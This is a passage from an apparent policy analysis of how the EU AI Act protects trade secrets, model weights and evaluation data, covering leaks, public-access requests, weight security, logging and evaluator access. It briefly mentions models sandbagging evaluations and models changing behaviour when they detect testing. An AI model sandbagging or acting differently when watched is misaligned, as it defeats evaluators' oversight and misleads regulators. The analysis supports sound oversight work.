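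Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. If the Commission obtained a copy of a model, it could not keep the copy just in case it became useful later. But it could probably keep the copy while a company challenged a fine in court, which can take years.

### The exceptions for trade secrets

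Article 78 makes an exception for "the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Trade Secrets Directive. There are four:

- exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, including press freedom;
- revealing misconduct or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest;
- workers telling their representatives something the representatives need to know to do their job;
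- protecting another legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

Article 5 gives a defence to anyone sued for revealing a trade secret. If one of the four cases applies, the court must dismiss the company's claim. The article does not require anyone to publish a secret or give anyone a right to obtain one, and it does not let a regulator publish code whenever it thinks the public would benefit. The directive's preamble adds that public authorities remain bound by their own confidentiality duties.

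If a company's source code showed that it had rigged the safety tests it reported to the Commission, an official who leaked the relevant lines to a newspaper might be able to rely on the misconduct exception, and the newspaper might be able to rely on press freedom. Leaking the weights would be much harder to justify, because they would probably reveal little about the misconduct but would give everyone a working model. It is uncertain how a court would apply these exceptions to an official, because the directive created them for disputes over trade secrets, while Article 78 imposes a duty on authorities.

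### Confidential files during a case

If the European Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate a model, its procedural regulation requires them to keep what they see confidential. The EU treaty rule on professional secrecy also binds them, even after their work ends. Before appointing experts, the Commission must assess whether they have security protocols, and it can dismiss anyone who fails to maintain adequate protection.

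CCIA Europe (2026) complained that the March draft did not require experts to delete information and gave providers no formal way to object to an expert. The July text gives experts the same cybersecurity and deletion duties as authorities and lets providers raise concerns about an expert's competence or independence. But the Commission may dismiss an expert over such concerns only if the provider's evidence is "manifestly and unequivocally" convincing. CCIA Europe also worried that one expert could evaluate several competing companies. The Commission must now consider an expert's previous evaluations and any contracts with AI providers in at least the past 12 months, but neither automatically disqualifies the expert.

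If the Commission issues preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the company under investigation can ask to see the file. This could expose other companies' secrets if the file contains them. If the Commission were investigating OpenAI, for example, the file might contain documents that Anthropic had supplied about its own safeguards.

In that example, OpenAI would receive the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with Anthropic's secrets redacted. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom OpenAI had named in advance could see the full file, and they could not pass on its contents to OpenAI. If they went to work for OpenAI or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, they would have to tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer had access to the documents. The Commission can require them to read the documents at its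 premises, and in exceptional cases can withhold documents even from them.

CCIA Europe called the draft's protections "disproportionately weak" and wanted only people who need the information to have access. The July text still lets the outside advisers see the whole file by default, but EU competition cases use similar arrangements.

The Commission can ask companies to identify their business secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If a company does not, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. It can also reject a claim, or decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. In either case, it must tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can still disclose the information, but it must give reasons and wait at least another week. The company could use that time to ask the EU courts to suspend the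 disclosure.

CCIA Europe considered one week too short for cases with many disputed documents, but the July text kept that deadline. The Commission can extend deadlines it sets itself, but this one is set in the regulation, so it is unclear whether a company could get more time. BSA wanted an independent official to oversee the procedure, as in competition cases. The July text did not add one, so the Commission rules on objections to its own plans.

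These detailed rules on business secrets apply to information that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings. An evaluation can take place before those proceedings, when companies have to rely on the more general duties in Article 78.

Article 78 leaves EU authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if this is necessary and an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article does not exclude code or weights from these exchanges, although a foreign regulator would more plausibly need the results of an evaluation than a copy of the model.

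### Requests from journalists and competitors

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's public-access law, lets EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, request documents that the Commission holds without giving a reason. A journalist or a competitor with an EU office could therefore ask for a model's weights. The request would fail if the evaluators had only used the weights on the provider's servers, because the Commission would have no copy to release. The Commission would probably still have the evaluators' notes and reports.

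If the Commission did have a copy of the weights or code, it could refuse to release it on the grounds that this would harm the company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there was an overriding public interest. Internal rules of the European Commission (2024) make refusal easier by creating a presumption of harm for certain kinds of case, so the applicant has to demonstrate an overriding public interest. The list includes competition cases, cases under the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act (two EU laws on large online companies), and "comparable administrative procedures". The AI Act is not listed, but the Commission would probably argue that its investigations of AI providers are comparable.

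A court might reject that argument. The EU courts have accepted such presumptions for mergers, state aid and some other procedures, according to the blog EU Law Analysis (2025). But no court had approved one for cases under the Digital Markets Act or Digital Services Act when the Commission wrote its rules, according to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*.

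The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) describes the closest parallel to a journalist's request. In September 2023, a journalist asked the Commission for the social media company X's report on the risks of its platform. The Commission relied on a general presumption and refused without assessing whether it could release parts of the report. The Ombudsman found this to be maladministration, but the Commission did not accept her non-binding recommendation.

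The Ombudsman's reasoning would not help much with a request for weights or code. She relied heavily on the Digital Services Act's requirement that platforms publish their risk reports, and the AI Act has no such requirement for weights or code. Even if the Commission had to assess each document individually, it would have good reasons to withhold both.

In a case about a Covid-19 vaccine, the EU General Court allowed the EU's medicines agency to withhold technical test results that BioNTech had submitted (Bollen 2026, *EU General Court*). The court accepted that the results could save competitors time and money, and that giving them to a regulator had not made them public. Bollen calls such wins for companies rare, and an appeal is pending. But the argument for withholding model weights would be stronger, because a competitor could use them to run the model straight away.

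A journalist would have a better chance of obtaining an evaluation's conclusions than the weights or code. Uuk wanted the Commission to publish redacted summaries of its evaluations, but the July text does not require this.

### The dispute over security

Confidentiality rules do not stop hackers. BSA's main security objection was that regulators would contradict themselves by expecting developers to guard their weights closely while forcing them to give others access. It cited a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that identified 38 ways to attack the security of model weights. BSA also worried that governments with weaker security or hostile intentions would demand the same access. It argued that the Commission could learn what it needed through a monitored API, joint tests or a secure computing environment that leaves the developer in control of the weights.

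BSA's objection is strongest when a developer has to hand over a copy of the weights, because thieves could then steal them from a second place. If evaluators work on the developer's systems instead, the weights stay there, and the added risk comes mainly from the evaluators' accounts and equipment.

The Commission's power to have logging switched off was also controversial. CCIA Europe argued that the power conflicts with Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity. It added that data protection authorities or financial regulators might also require logs. BSA pointed out that without logs, a company could not check whether evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose. Uuk supported the power because a company that could watch the tests might change how its model behaved.

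The conflict with the duty in Article 55(1)(d) is probably a bigger problem in practice than in law. The Commission enforces that duty itself and could hardly fine a company for following the Commission's own order. But a company without logs might not notice that someone had stolen an evaluator's password, and would struggle to trace a leak. BSA suggested that the two sides agree on a logging method, which seems a sensible compromise. For example, an independent party could keep the logs and give the company access only after the evaluation or a security incident.

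The March draft, quoted in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), would have let the Commission order a provider to "disable and remove" logging measures. The July text drops "and remove". Both versions limit such orders to what is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

### How much access evaluators need

BSA's claim that a monitored API could be enough is questionable. Uuk cites a January 2026 paper in which Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators can usually only send prompts to a model and read its answers. They cannot examine its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt) or its gradients (which measure how small changes to the weights would affect its output). A model's answers alone may not reveal sandbagging, which METR warned about when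 it tested OpenAI's o3.

Uuk also wanted evaluators to test models with and without their safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. A company could provide both versions through an API. Studying activations or gradients requires deeper access, but evaluators could do this on the company's computers, without receiving a copy of the model. BSA's proposed secure environment could allow this if evaluators could run their own analysis software in it.

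The AI Office is exploring a similar approach. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announced an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". These give independent evaluators extended "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The Office is still asking what access would be appropriate, how long it should last, and when a company could redact or delay a report. The workshop concerns evaluations of systemic risk in general, so it does not settle how the Commission will use its power to order access.

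The Office also plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Those criteria would help the Office judge whether an evaluator's findings are reliable, but a qualified, independent evaluator could still have poor computer security.

### The AI Office's ability to protect a copy

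The Commission's general rules require it to protect information at a level "commensurate with identified risks". These rules, Article 78 and the procedural regulation set no specific technical standard for storing weights, such as keeping them on computers with no internet connection. CCIA Europe asked for a stronger cybersecurity provision covering the Commission as well as its experts. The July text extended Article 78's duties to experts but added no detailed security rules for the Commission's own staff.

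Documents sent digitally to the Commission need a qualified electronic signature, which helps prove who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it, but does not hide its contents. The procedural regulation does not mention encryption, although the Commission can issue technical specifications for sending files.

In late July 2026, Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. This gives some idea of how many evaluations the unit could run, but little idea of whether it could store a model securely. If weights leaked from the Commission, the developer could seek compensation in the EU courts but could not recover the copies. The Office therefore has a practical reason to examine models on the developer's systems whenever it can.
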